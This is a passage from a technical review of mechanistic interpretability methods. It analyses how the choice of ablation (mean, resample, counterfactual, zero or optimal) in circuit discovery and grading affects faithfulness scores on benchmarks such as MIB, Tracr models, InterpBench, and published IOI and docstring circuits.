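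The errors cannot be used to calculate a matched advantage. In Llama-3.2-1B, the two searches for the agreement task returned the same 26 edges, yet the error was 0.80 with corrupted-prompt ablation and 0.75 with mean ablation. The errors for the same circuit on the same data could differ only if the grading ablation also changed. The table therefore probably contains only matched scores, without the mismatched scores needed for comparison. Most of the Llama circuits are also poor, since an error of 0.80 means the circuit disagrees with the model on four prompts out of five.

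Even a low overlap would not prove that two circuits score differently. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC on a copying task in five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They kept the task the same but varied how common the prompt tokens were. The 75 resulting circuits differed in structure, but edges found only with rare tokens, for example, also helped on prompts with common ones. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that a search picks one of many interchangeable circuits, and that small differences in the input determine which one.

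Bayat Makou and colleagues' result shows that researchers have to grade circuits to learn whether they are interchangeable. It does not show that circuits found with different ablations are interchangeable, because the study changed the prompts and not the ablation. Some evaluations also keep every outgoing edge of any node that sends at least one edge in the circuit, which raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over keeping only the edges that the search had selected. The extra edges can make two different circuits look equally good, which could hide a real advantage from matching the ablations.

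### Three searches graded the same way

The circuit track of MIB, Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, comes closest to a direct test. It includes three versions of EAP, which use mean, counterfactual and optimal ablation for discovery. MIB then grades all the resulting circuits with counterfactual ablation, using paired prompts that push the model towards a different answer.

The relevant score is the integrated circuit–model distance (CMD). For each search, the benchmark plots faithfulness against size for nine circuits that contain between 0.1% and 50% of the model's edges. CMD is the area between this curve and a horizontal line at 1, so lower is better, and 0 means that circuits of every size match the full model. Circuits with a faithfulness of 0.8 at every size would score about 0.2.

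Random edges score about 0.75, which is the area one gets if faithfulness stays near 0 until the circuit contains half of the edges and then rises linearly to 1 for the full model. CMD gives a lot of weight to large circuits. As long as faithfulness lies between 0 and 1, all the circuits with fewer than 5% of the edges (about 1,600 in GPT-2 small) can together add at most 0.05 to the score.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reprints the scores next to those of newer methods. Besides IOI, the tasks are two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the easy and challenge sets of ARC, a collection of school science questions. A dash means there is no score.

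| Task and model | EAP with means | EAP with counterfactuals (matched) | EAP with optimal constants | Random edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| IOI, Gemma-2 | 0.25 | 0.06 | – | 0.69 |
| IOI, Llama-3.1 | 0.04 | 0.01 | – | 0.74 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 | 0.07 | 0.01 | – | 0.75 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
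| Multiple choice, Gemma-2 | 0.20 | 0.08 | – | 0.68 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 | 0.16 | 0.09 | – | 0.74 |
| ARC easy, Gemma-2 | 0.22 | 0.04 | – | 0.68 |
| ARC easy, Llama-3.1 | 0.28 | 0.11 | – | 0.74 |
| ARC challenge, Llama-3.1 | 0.20 | 0.18 | – | 0.74 |

The matched search has the best score in all eleven rows. Its lead over the search with mean ablation ranges from 0.02 to 0.26 and averages 0.12. In the three rows that include optimal ablation, the matched search beats the average of the two mismatched searches by 0.265 for IOI in GPT-2 small, 0.02 for IOI in Qwen-2.5 and 0.09 for multiple choice in Qwen-2.5.

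The large gap in GPT-2 small is compatible with the results of Méloux and colleagues, who found identical IOI circuits in that model whether they ablated with corrupted prompts or with means. They used EAP-IG instead of plain EAP, and their circuits had 20 edges. Two searches can select the same top 20 edges but differ in the next few thousand. The smallest circuit that MIB grades in that model has about 32 edges, and CMD depends mostly on circuits with thousands.

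EAP with optimal constants scored 0.30 in GPT-2 small, slightly worse than EAP with means. This is surprising because when Li and Janson ablated single components of that model on the same task, the ranking from optimal ablation was closer to the counterfactual ranking than the ranking from mean ablation was. That suggested EAP with optimal constants would score between the mean and counterfactual versions. Agreement about the effects of single components apparently does not carry over to circuits that EAP builds from gradient estimates.

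The small gap for IOI in Qwen-2.5 is only weak evidence that matching is unimportant there, because plain EAP found poor circuits. With the same kind of counterfactual prompts and the same grader, EAP-IG scored 0.02 and EAP scored 0.15, so the EAP circuits were at least 0.13 worse than the best attainable score. A search that misses by this much could lose most of the benefit of matching. In GPT-2 small, EAP and EAP-IG both scored 0.03, so there is no sign of a similar shortfall.

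The matched search's lead also depends on which score is used. MIB's other score, the circuit performance ratio (CPR), is the area under the faithfulness curve, so circuits that outperform the full model score higher. On CPR, the matched search beats the search with means in nine of the eleven rows. It loses on IOI in Llama-3.1 (0.85 against 0.98) and more clearly on IOI in Qwen-2.5 (0.26 against 0.71). The CPR and CMD figures are too inconsistent to come from the same curves, so the benchmark must select edges differently for the two scores.

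### What one grading column leaves open

Mueller and colleagues report that counterfactual patching outperforms other common methods. They explain the EAP scores by saying that the counterfactual setting more closely resembles the setting in which they evaluate the circuits. If this explanation is right, counterfactual patching outperforms the other methods only when the circuits are also evaluated with counterfactual ablation.

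Both readings are plausible. Counterfactual discovery might simply be better, because a paired prompt shares most of its words with the original, so the difference between the two sets of activations mostly reflects the task. An average over many prompts also differs from the original in ways unrelated to the task, such as whether the sentence mentions a store or a school, and these differences could distort EAP's estimates. If that explains the lead, counterfactual circuits should do well under any sensible grader.

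Alternatively, the lead might come from using the same ablation for discovery and grading. Counterfactual grading gives every edge outside the circuit a value that pushes the model towards the wrong name. A search with counterfactuals measures how much damage each of these values does, so it can keep the edges where the damage would be greatest. A search with means doesn't measure this, so it may leave out an edge that is harmless when it carries an average but harmful when it carries a different name. If matching explains the lead, the search with means should score higher when the grader also uses means.

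MIB grades only with counterfactuals, so nobody can separate these explanations from its scores. Grading the same circuits with means would do it. Let g be the lead of the counterfactual circuits under counterfactual grading, which is 0.26 for IOI in GPT-2 small, and let d be the lead of the mean circuits under mean grading, which is unknown. By the arithmetic of a crossed table,

average matched advantage = (g + d) / 2

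and

difference in circuit quality = (g − d) / 2.

If d were 0.26, matching would account for the whole lead, and the two searches would be equally good. If d were −0.26, counterfactual circuits would win by the same margin under both graders, and matching would contribute nothing. If d were 0, matching and the difference between the searches would each account for 0.13. The sign of d would be informative even if a unit of CMD is not equally important under both graders.

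A third column that uses optimal ablation as the grader would give a more neutral comparison of the mean and counterfactual searches, since neither used optimal constants and so neither would match the grader exactly. With all three columns, each of the three EAP searches would have one matched score and two mismatched ones.

The extra columns would need no new searches. Researchers submit to MIB by uploading either lists of edges or an importance score for each edge, and the organisers compute the faithfulness. The organisers could regrade the stored circuits with other replacements, though this would require more runs of each model.

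The 2025 shared task, which invited researchers to submit new methods to the benchmark, did not add such experiments. Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track, and Arad and colleagues graded all of them with counterfactual ablation. The benchmark also supplies a fixed counterfactual prompt for every training and validation example, so entrants could search for circuits and tune their methods with the same kind of ablation used for grading. One entry, Isolating Path Effects, can either remove the effect of a path through the model or replace it with the effect from a counterfactual prompt, and the results list the counterfactual version.

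For IOI in GPT-2 small, the best new entries scored 0.02, against 0.03 for EAP with counterfactuals. Changing the discovery ablation in that model shifts the score by 0.26, which is 26 times that improvement. If even a tenth of the 0.26 comes from matching the grading ablation, a method that searches with another ablation would be at a disadvantage larger than the new entries' improvement over EAP. The leaderboard remains open, and ranking its entries under a second grading ablation would show whether such methods deserve their low places.

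Some later work outside the leaderboard grades circuits with more than one ablation. Zhang and colleagues graded IOI and docstring circuits with both mean and resampling ablations, but used only counterfactual replacements in the six MIB settings they studied. Geng and colleagues graded the output of automated searches under several ablations and compared circuits from the same discovery method. To measure a matched advantage for circuits in language models, researchers would have to vary both the grading ablation, as these studies do, and the search ablation, as MIB does. MIB also applies the three EAP searches to a model trained to contain a known circuit, where the results can be scored against the correct edges without a grading ablation.

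## Tests on models whose mechanism is known

Researchers obtain models with known circuits either by writing a mechanism directly into the weights or by training a network to adopt one. The list of correct edges in such a model depends on an ablation. A search that uses the same ablation may therefore still have an advantage, even though scoring it against the list requires no further ablation.

### A program compiled into weights

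Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a small transformer, which then executes the program exactly. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two such models, and Miller and colleagues later examined what the correct circuits in those two models are.

The X-Proportion model reads a sequence of letters and outputs, at each position, the share of letters so far that are "x". For y, x, z, x, w it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5, 0.4. Only one MLP layer and one attention head contribute to the output. The MLP layer marks each "x", and the head averages the marks over the current and earlier positions. Three edges carry the marks through the model: input to MLP layer, MLP layer to head, and head to output. A fourth edge runs directly from the input to the head, which uses it only for the position of each token, to determine which marks to average.

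Those positions are the same for every prompt, so resampling the direct edge does not change them or the output. A circuit graded by resampling can therefore leave the edge out. Zero ablation deletes the positions, so a circuit graded that way must include the edge.

Conmy and colleagues included the direct edge in their list of correct edges. Miller and colleagues compared this list with the results of three search methods: ACDC, subnetwork probing and head importance scoring. All three use or approximate resampling. Subnetwork probing learns a mask that ablates as much of the model as possible while keeping the KL divergence low, and head importance scoring estimates the effect of each ablation from gradients. None of the methods fully recovered the list. When Miller and colleagues used the list of edges that resampling requires instead, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

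The tests used receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curves to measure recovery of the correct edges. A search ranks the edges by importance, and a threshold determines how many to keep. For each threshold, the curve plots the share of correct edges kept against the share of incorrect edges kept. The area under the curve, or AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct edge ranks above a randomly chosen incorrect one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores 0.5 on average.

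X-Proportion is small enough to work this out by hand. Ignoring the idle components and treating the head as having a single input leaves six possible edges. Zero ablation requires four of them and resampling requires three. A search with resampling finds no effect for the direct edge, which therefore ties with the two edges the program never uses. Against the zero-ablation list, this search orders six of the eight pairs of correct and incorrect edges correctly and ties on two, which gives a score of 7/8, counting each tie as half. A search with zeros ranks the direct edge, which resampling does not require, above the unused edges and possibly above some of the other three.

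| | Scored against edges that zero ablation requires | Scored against edges that resampling requires |
|---|---|---|
| Search with resampling | 0.875 | 1 |
| Search with zeros | 1 | 0.67 to 1 |

The experiment by Miller and colleagues corresponds to the first row. The calculation shows that a matched advantage can appear even when nobody runs an ablated circuit to obtain the scores, because the list of correct edges itself depends on the ablation that would have been used for grading.

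The other model, Reverse, turns 1, 0, 2, 2, 2 into 2, 2, 2, 0, 1. A token's destination depends only on its position and the length of the list, so resampling between lists of equal length leaves this part of the computation intact, whereas zero ablation destroys it. All three methods again perfectly recovered the edges needed under resampling.

Miller and colleagues also adapted subnetwork probing and head importance scoring to score edges directly. Conmy and colleagues had run both methods on nodes and then kept every edge between two important nodes, even though such an edge can be unimportant. The adaptation does not explain Miller and colleagues' result, because they compared the adapted methods with both lists.

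Two researchers could both report resample ablation on X-Proportion and need different circuits, because the correct edges also depend on how the inputs are corrupted. Conmy and colleagues report that they randomised the positional embeddings in their corrupted inputs because otherwise they recovered none of the components that depend only on position. With that change, the original and corrupted inputs have different positional embeddings, so resampling removes the original positional information and the direct edge becomes necessary.

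Miller and colleagues warn that overlap with a "ground truth" can mislead if researchers found the ground truth with a different ablation. X-Proportion clearly illustrates their view that the ablation helps define the task. People can agree on what the program does but disagree about whether working out positions is part of the task, so omitting the direct edge is not an error about the mechanism.

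This does not show that matched advantages are equally harmless in language models. As Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench*, most weights and activations in a Tracr model are zero, and its features do not share dimensions. An unusual replacement value therefore has few ways to disturb later components. This makes compiled models good for showing how ablations differ in the information they remove, but poor for detecting circuits that have adapted to an ablation's side effects.

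*Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reports scores for earlier search methods on four Tracr tasks, ablating with both zeros and random replacements. However, it counts an attention component as correct if the component writes anything other than zero to the residual stream, even if that output is constant. The list of correct components therefore resembles the one that zero ablation requires, and comparing the two ablations against this list alone would favour zeros.

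### Training a network to contain a circuit

Gupta and colleagues wanted models with known circuits whose weights look more like those of ordinary networks. Their benchmark, InterpBench, contains 86 small transformers. Most of them implement Tracr programs, and one implements a simplified IOI circuit. The training method is called Strict Interchange Intervention Training (SIIT), and "interchange intervention" is another name for resample ablation. It assigns each step of a known program to a component of a new network and then trains the network towards three goals:

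- When a step of the program takes its value from another input, and the matching component takes its activation from that same input, the program and the network should give the same output.
- When a component with no assigned step takes its activation from another input, the network should still give the right answer for the original input.
- With no intervention, the network should give the right answer.

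An earlier version of the method lacked the second goal, and unassigned components often influenced the output. With that goal, a component lies outside the circuit if resampling it makes no difference. Such a component can still send a constant signal that other components rely on, as the direct edge does in X-Proportion.

Gupta and colleagues checked their 16 main models by ablating one node at a time. Under resampling and mean ablation, no node outside a circuit changed more than 9% of outputs, and most changed none. Under zero ablation, at least one outside node had an effect in eight of the 16 models. In a model that compares the shares of opening and closing brackets, at least half of the outside nodes each changed 75% or more of the outputs. The activations of most outside nodes with large effects barely varied, which suggests that zero ablation was removing constant signals, but a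 few nodes did not fit this pattern. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely correct, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

They also ablated all the outside nodes at once, as a faithfulness test would. Across the 14 classification models, the planted circuit's accuracy averaged 80% under zero ablation and 86% under mean ablation, with a low of 63% under mean ablation. So the intended mechanism can still get a mediocre score. A search that maximised accuracy under mean ablation might therefore add nodes that the designers had tried to exclude.

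The training probably explains part of this shortfall. For these 16 models, it resampled only one outside node at a time, so nothing prevented the outside nodes from backing each other up. To discourage such backups in models added later, Gupta and colleagues resampled a random set of outside nodes together, on average half of them.

### Three discovery ablations and one planted circuit

For MIB, Mueller and colleagues trained their own IOI model with SIIT. It has six layers with four heads each and implements a simplified circuit with duplicate token, S-inhibition and name mover steps. They ran many search methods on it and calculated the AUROC over edges. The table shows the edge-based methods that use an ablation. One version of EAP-IG interpolates between input embeddings, and the other interpolates between activations inside the model.

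| Search method | Discovery ablation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | Mean | 0.78 |
| EAP | Optimal | 0.77 |
| EAP | Counterfactual | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, embeddings | Counterfactual | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, activations | Counterfactual | 0.81 |
| UGS | Counterfactual | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | Counterfactual | 0.28 |
| Random scores | None | 0.44 |

The counterfactual version of EAP comes last of the three EAP versions here. On MIB's public test sets, where the grading also used counterfactuals, it had a better CMD score than the other two in every language-model comparison. If counterfactual discovery found better circuits in general, it should also have recovered more of the planted one. The planted circuit should, if anything, have favoured counterfactuals, because SIIT also replaces activations with those from other prompts. The result therefore favours the explanation that the lead on the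 language models came from matching the grading ablation.

The score may be lower because a counterfactual prompt can share too much with the original. The planted name mover raises the logits of all names except the one the circuit inhibits, so it must receive the names. If the paired prompt changes only the third name, both prompts still introduce the same two people in the same order. An edge that carries those names would then look unimportant, much as the direct edge does in X-Proportion. Replacing the edge's value with its average over many prompts would remove the names and reveal the edge. Anyone with the edge scores could check whether the counterfactual search missed such edges.

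The evidence is weak, though, because it comes from one model and one task, and the gaps are small. EAP with means and EAP with counterfactuals differ by 0.05. Random scores were 0.06 below their expected value of 0.5, and the two versions of EAP-IG differ by 0.10 although both use counterfactuals.

Two methods can also rank differently on a single model than they do across many. Gupta and colleagues compared EAP with EAP-IG on their 16 main models and found EAP-IG clearly better. A randomly chosen EAP score from those results is higher than a randomly chosen EAP-IG score only about 11% of the time. Yet on MIB's model, EAP with counterfactuals scores 0.02 higher than the version of EAP-IG that interpolates embeddings. Gupta and colleagues also observed very small gradients in SIIT models, which could make EAP's estimates less reliable than usual under any ablation.

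The AUROC of 0.28 for exact edge patching is a more serious reason for caution. This method measures the effect of each counterfactual replacement directly, whereas EAP only estimates it, yet it usually ranked edges in the planted circuit below edges outside it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few prompts for this slow method, and that effects measured one edge at a time may not predict what happens when many edges are ablated together. Too few prompts would normally push the score towards 0.5, so they do not easily explain one this far below it. Because EAP scored 0.45 higher than the exact measurement it approximates, a difference of 0.05 between two estimates is hard to interpret.

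The list of correct edges may itself contain errors. Gupta and colleagues assigned each step of their IOI circuit to an entire layer, so training did not determine which of the layer's four heads should carry out the step. Mueller and colleagues say they followed these methods closely. If they used the same assignment, some edges on their list may belong to heads that contribute nothing, and a search would lose points for correctly ranking those edges low.

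### Planted circuits in later work

More recent studies use more models, but they compare search methods and keep the type of replacement fixed. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) added eight models to InterpBench and tested on 16 held-out cases. They trained a graph neural network, which takes graphs as input, to predict circuit edges from the known circuits of other models. Its median AUROC was 0.946. A different method, which learns a separate mask for each model and replaces masked edges with corrupted activations, reached 0.950.

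Even with AUROC scores this high, a method can rank many other edges above those in a small circuit. Suppose that 20 of a model's 1,000 edges belong to the circuit. With an AUROC of 0.95, the average circuit edge ranks below 5% of the other 980, or 49 edges, so a researcher who kept the top 20 could miss much of the circuit. The graph neural network is also trained on circuits that SIIT planted by resampling, so the edges it learns to classify as correct depend on that choice of ablation, even though it does not search for a faithful circuit.

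*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) counts errors instead, which gives a better idea of what searches get wrong. On 16 InterpBench cases, missed edges made up about 72% of the errors for EAP and 75% for EAP-IG. One would expect a search to miss planted edges that carry information the replacement preserves, but a search that keeps too few edges would also miss some. Separating the two causes would require comparing several discovery ablations on the same models.

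Such a comparison would also need a carefully checked list of edges. InterpBench's evaluator keeps whole nodes, and Geng and colleagues found that copying its listed edges into an edge-based test can drop contributions that the node-based test preserves. Before studying how faithfulness ranks circuits on ten of these tasks, they kept every outgoing edge of each circuit node and confirmed that the converted circuits reproduced the original outputs under resample, mean and zero ablation. This makes the two evaluators agree under each ablation, but results can still differ between ablations.

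Researchers could test how much the planting method matters by training several networks on the same program, using resampling in SIIT's second goal for some and means or zeros for others, and then running the same search on every network with each discovery ablation. If each search recovered circuits best when its ablation matched the one used in training, scoring against the known edges would be no more neutral than scoring with a grading ablation. If the same search did best on every network, that would be good evidence that its ablation finds better circuits. Gupta and colleagues usually needed between one and eight hours on a single GPU to train a model, so a small group could run the experiment.

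## Published circuits graded again under other ablations

Researchers can measure how much a score depends on the grading ablation without running a new search, by grading an existing circuit again with a different ablation. Each such study fills in one row of a table whose rows are search ablations and whose columns are grading ablations. One row is not enough to separate the effect of matching from how hard each grading ablation is, but it shows how much a published score would change and whether the conclusions drawn from it would still hold.

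### Three circuits found by hand

Wang and colleagues obtained their score of 87% for the IOI circuit with mean ablation, keeping each of its heads only at the token positions where it should act. Miller and colleagues repeated the test with variations and found that resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, a difference that was significant when they ablated heads (p = 0.00001) but not edges. Ablating edges instead of heads raised the scores substantially. Ablating at every token position, instead of only at those the circuit specifies, lowered them.

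Miller and colleagues classify the path patching in the original search as resample ablation of edges, so a test that resamples edges is the closest match. Edge ablation at the specified positions is also the fairest test of the original hypothesis, since Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of edges and positions. Yet the median score for this kind of test was well over 100%, so the closer match pushed the score past the model's performance instead of bringing it nearer. One likely reason is that Wang and colleagues patched one path at a time, whereas the test ablates everything outside the circuit at once. They never measured that combined effect during the search, so they could not correct for it.

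Even "mean ablation" covers a range of tests, because the mean can be taken over different numbers of prompts. Wang and colleagues averaged over about seven prompts per template. When Miller and colleagues varied the number, faithfulness rose steadily as the number of prompts increased. This makes sense if we think of resampling as a mean over one prompt. A mean over seven prompts still carries traces of seven sets of names, and these traces fade as more prompts are added. Two researchers who both report mean ablation may therefore be using tests of different difficulty.

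The order of averaging also affects the score. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first and then took the percentage. Taking the percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives much higher figures. The percentages also vary widely between prompts. The middle half spans up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reach tens of thousands of percent. With this much variation, an advantage of a few points from matching the ablations would be hard to detect on a small set of prompts.

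In 2023 Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak found the docstring circuit in a four-layer model without MLP layers. The circuit predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. They graded it by resampling whole heads and counting how often the right name got the highest logit. Miller and colleagues found that, under edge ablation, the circuit scored significantly better with means than with resampling. They remark that Heimersheim and Janiak might have trusted their circuit less if they had resampled edges, and more if they had used means on edges. Restricting the circuit to its stated token positions gave low scores, which suggests that much of its computation happens at other positions.

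The most extreme case is a circuit in Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, that recalls which sport an athlete plays. The original researchers used activations from prompts about athletes in other sports, so resampling is the matching ablation for grading. Under resampling, the circuit named the right sport 0% of the time, the same as the fully ablated model. It did much better under mean ablation. With three possible sports, a fully ablated model scores about 33% under mean ablation, which is chance. It scores 0% under resampling because the paired prompt always pushes it towards a wrong sport. Miller and colleagues point out that the original researchers wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find a complete circuit, so the 0% score does not refute their work.

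### Eight circuits under three replacements

In the fullest recent comparison, Zhang and colleagues graded four IOI circuits in GPT-2 small and four docstring circuits under resample, mean and optimal ablation.

The searches that found these eight circuits, by hand or with ACDC, EAP-IG or Edge Pruning, all used activations from individual corrupted prompts. The resampling column below therefore shows the matched scores. The number in parentheses is the score's distance from 1.

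| Circuit | Resampling (matched) | Means | Optimal ablation | Closest to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, by hand, 26 heads | 0.644 (0.356) | 0.956 (0.044) | 0.906 (0.094) | Means |
| IOI, ACDC, 402 edges | 0.887 (0.113) | 1.167 (0.167) | 0.869 (0.131) | Resampling |
| IOI, EAP-IG, 6,498 edges | 0.905 (0.095) | 0.987 (0.013) | 0.985 (0.015) | Means |
| IOI, Edge Pruning, 256–268 edges | 1.002 (0.002) | 1.486 (0.486) | 0.971 (0.029) | Resampling |
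| Docstring, by hand, 8 heads | 0.765 (0.235) | 1.017 (0.017) | 0.998 (0.002) | Optimal |
| Docstring, ACDC, 129 edges | 0.918 (0.082) | 0.729 (0.271) | 1.006 (0.006) | Optimal |
| Docstring, ACDC, 52 edges | 0.866 (0.134) | 0.990 (0.010) | 0.898 (0.102) | Means |
| Docstring, EAP-IG, 500 edges | 0.842 (0.158) | 0.651 (0.349) | 1.043 (0.043) | Optimal |

The matched score is closest to 1 in only two of the eight rows and furthest from 1 in four. The average distance from 1 is 0.147 under resampling, 0.170 under mean ablation and 0.053 under optimal ablation. Optimal ablation has an advantage because Zhang and colleagues trained its constants separately for each finished circuit.

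The small lead of resampling over means comes from how Zhang and colleagues chose some of the circuits. EAP-IG and Edge Pruning can each produce circuits of many sizes, and Zhang and colleagues took the smallest one that scored at least 0.85 under resampling on a separate set of validation prompts. The three circuits chosen this way have an average distance from 1 of 0.085 under resampling and 0.283 under means. For the other five, it is 0.184 under resampling and 0.102 under means. The threshold adds a match between selection and test to the existing one between search and test, because it selects for a good score under resampling without constraining the score under means.

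Hand-found and automated circuits also differ. Both hand-found circuits score closer to 1 under mean ablation than under resampling, while four of the six automated circuits score closer to 1 under resampling. This would be expected if automated searches fit a circuit numerically to the replacement and manual work does not. But there are only eight circuits, and the two groups were graded slightly differently, since the hand-found circuits keep whole heads and the automated ones keep selected edges.

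The match is also incomplete because the searches and the grading used different metrics. The automated searches minimised KL divergence, whereas the faithfulness scores compare the logit of the right answer with the highest logit among the wrong answers. A search can therefore reach a low KL divergence and still find a circuit whose score in the matched column is not 1.

Edge Pruning shows the widest gap. Its IOI circuits almost exactly match the model's average logit difference under resample ablation but reach about one and a half times that value under mean ablation. If the model's logit difference is 3.5 and the baseline is near 0, a score of 1.486 corresponds to a logit difference of about 5.2. One possible explanation is that the circuits are adapted to resampling. Resampled edges carry stray names that compete with the right answer, so a circuit that favors the right answer just enough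 to match the model's average despite these names will exceed that average when mean ablation removes them. The scores could also be a coincidence, if the circuits lack some of the negative name movers and the stray names happen to offset their absence. Grading the circuits again with the missing negative name movers restored would help distinguish these explanations.

The two ACDC docstring circuits come from the same algorithm with different thresholds. The larger one has 77 more edges and scores higher under resampling (0.918 against 0.866) but much lower under mean ablation (0.729 against 0.990). Even so, at least some of the extra edges seem to carry computations that the model uses, rather than helping only under the ablation used in the search. The larger circuit reproduces more of the model's mistakes under all three ablations: 56.3% against 42.0% under resampling, 53.3% against 37.2%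 under mean ablation, and 41.5% against 39.1% under optimal ablation. A match requires the same wrong name out of 14 candidates, so a circuit can't reach these rates just by making more errors.

Under mean ablation, all four kinds of IOI circuit, including the one found by hand, reproduce at least 97.3% of the model's correct answers but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors. To find out what was missing, Zhang and colleagues added 63 combinations of head and token position to the hand-found circuit. They searched for these additions using mean ablation, then graded the extended circuit under both mean and resample ablation on 26,000 new prompts, including 225 that the model got wrong.

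| Agreement with the model | Original circuit | Extended circuit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors, means (matched) | 14.2% | 75.1% | +60.9 points |
| Errors, resampling | 40.9% | 60.9% | +20.0 points |
| Correct answers, means (matched) | 99.3% | 98.9% | −0.4 points |
| Correct answers, resampling | 91.4% | 97.7% | +6.3 points |

The improvement on errors is three times as large under the matched grader. This is partly because the original circuit already reproduced 40.9% of errors under resampling, which left less room for improvement. But the extension also closed a larger share of the remaining gap under mean ablation (71%) than under resampling (34%). Random extensions of the same structure reached a median of 29.3% under mean ablation, a gain of about 15 points, so the chosen extension clearly did better than chance there. Zhang and colleagues give no such comparison for resampling,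 so it is hard to say how much of the 20-point gain is due to the choice of heads. The extension does do well on one mismatched test, improving agreement on correct answers under resampling, which the search did not use.

### A finding that depends on the grader

The ablation used to grade a circuit can also change a scientific conclusion. Bayat Makou and colleagues found their 75 copying circuits by running ACDC with resample ablation on five Pythia models, using prompts from four bands of word frequency and a mixed control. Each prompt consists of five tokens, a target token, ten unrelated tokens and then the first five tokens again. The model should continue with the target.

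They then separated the edges found under all five conditions (the shared core) from those found under only one. If the edges found only with rare words were specialised for rare words, adding them to the core should help most on prompts with rare words. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more the added edges raised accuracy on their own band than on the others.

| Model | Resampling (matched) | Means | Zeros |
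|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Pythia-160M | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Pythia-410M | 1.6 | 6.8 | −0.1 |
| Pythia-1B | 2.8 | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.3 | 4.8 | 0.1 |

The advantage is statistically significant in all five models under resampling, the ablation also used to find the circuits (p ≤ 0.028). It is not significant in any model under mean ablation (p ≥ 0.093), and it nearly disappears under zero ablation. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the apparent specialisation is probably a product of resampling.

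The evidence for their explanation, that resampling created the effect, is weaker than the pattern of p-values suggests. In the three largest models, the advantage is about two to four times as large under mean ablation as under resampling, but it falls short of significance because the results vary more. Zero ablation supports the explanation only in Pythia-160M, where the added edges raised accuracy by 12.7 points on their own band and by the same amount on the others. In the three largest models, circuits under zero ablation perform near chance, so no band could show much of an advantage, and in the smallest model the added edges reduced accuracy.

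Their wider conclusion, that the circuits are not really specialised, has better support. Under resampling, the added edges raised accuracy by 12 to 76 points on their own band and nearly as much on the other bands. A two-point advantage is small by comparison, whatever its cause.

The means also produced much lower scores. On the band used to find them, the circuits' average accuracy in the five models ranged from 42% to 96% under resampling, but only from 14% to 68% under means. The IOI results showed the reverse, with higher scores under means, and the design of the corrupted prompts probably explains the difference. These prompts differ from the originals only in the repeated tokens at the end. Because the model processes text from left to right, its activations at the first 16 positions are identical in both prompts, and resampling an edge changes nothing there. Edges outside the circuit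 can therefore still carry information about the target token and the tokens before it. Means replace activations at every position and remove that information. A circuit found by resampling did not need to include all the edges that carry it, much as resampling let searches omit the edge with positional information in one of the Tracr models.

Mean ablation removes more information than resampling, and the circuit is incomplete only when graded with mean ablation. The drop is therefore not evidence that the search exploited side effects of resampling. The same difference may explain why the shared core collapses under mean ablation in the three largest models. Bayat Makou and colleagues caution that the gains in those models start from a baseline close to zero.

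### Grading nodes when the search selected edges

A search and a test can also differ in which parts they ablate. ACDC selects edges, but many studies grade circuits by whole nodes, which restores edges the search had removed. Bayat Makou and colleagues graded the shared core both ways with the same resampled activations. Its accuracy was 12% to 62% when they kept only the selected edges and 51% to 99% when they kept whole nodes. The gap grew from 22 percentage points in the smallest model to 85 in the largest.

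This mismatch raises the score because the mismatched test ablates less of the model. A mismatched test is therefore not necessarily stricter than a matched one.

Ablating less does not always raise the score. Miller and colleagues got higher scores on the IOI circuit from edge ablation, even though it cuts every connection that node ablation cuts, plus others. The measure may partly explain the difference. Logit differences have no upper limit, so removing connections that work against the right answer can push a circuit's score above the model's. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, and the larger Pythia models already get at least 92.9% of the copying prompts right.

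### How much of the model the test removes

Some results hold up well when researchers grade with a different ablation. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They found circuits with EAP-IG and with relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the gradient in attribution patching with a modified backward signal. Both methods compare original inputs with corrupted ones. For each task, they kept the units that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the examples. A unit was either a whole component (a head or an MLP layer) or a single neuron inside an MLP layer.

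Their tests ablate the circuit and leave the rest of the model running, the reverse of a faithfulness test. They measured necessity as the extra accuracy the model loses when they ablate the circuit instead of a random set of the same size, divided by the model's normal accuracy. They measured specificity as the extra accuracy the model loses on a task when they ablate that task's circuit instead of those of other tasks. The main experiments used zero ablation, and an appendix repeats them with means over the corrupted inputs.

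| Circuits | Necessity, zeros | Necessity, means | Specificity, zeros | Specificity, means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Components, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |

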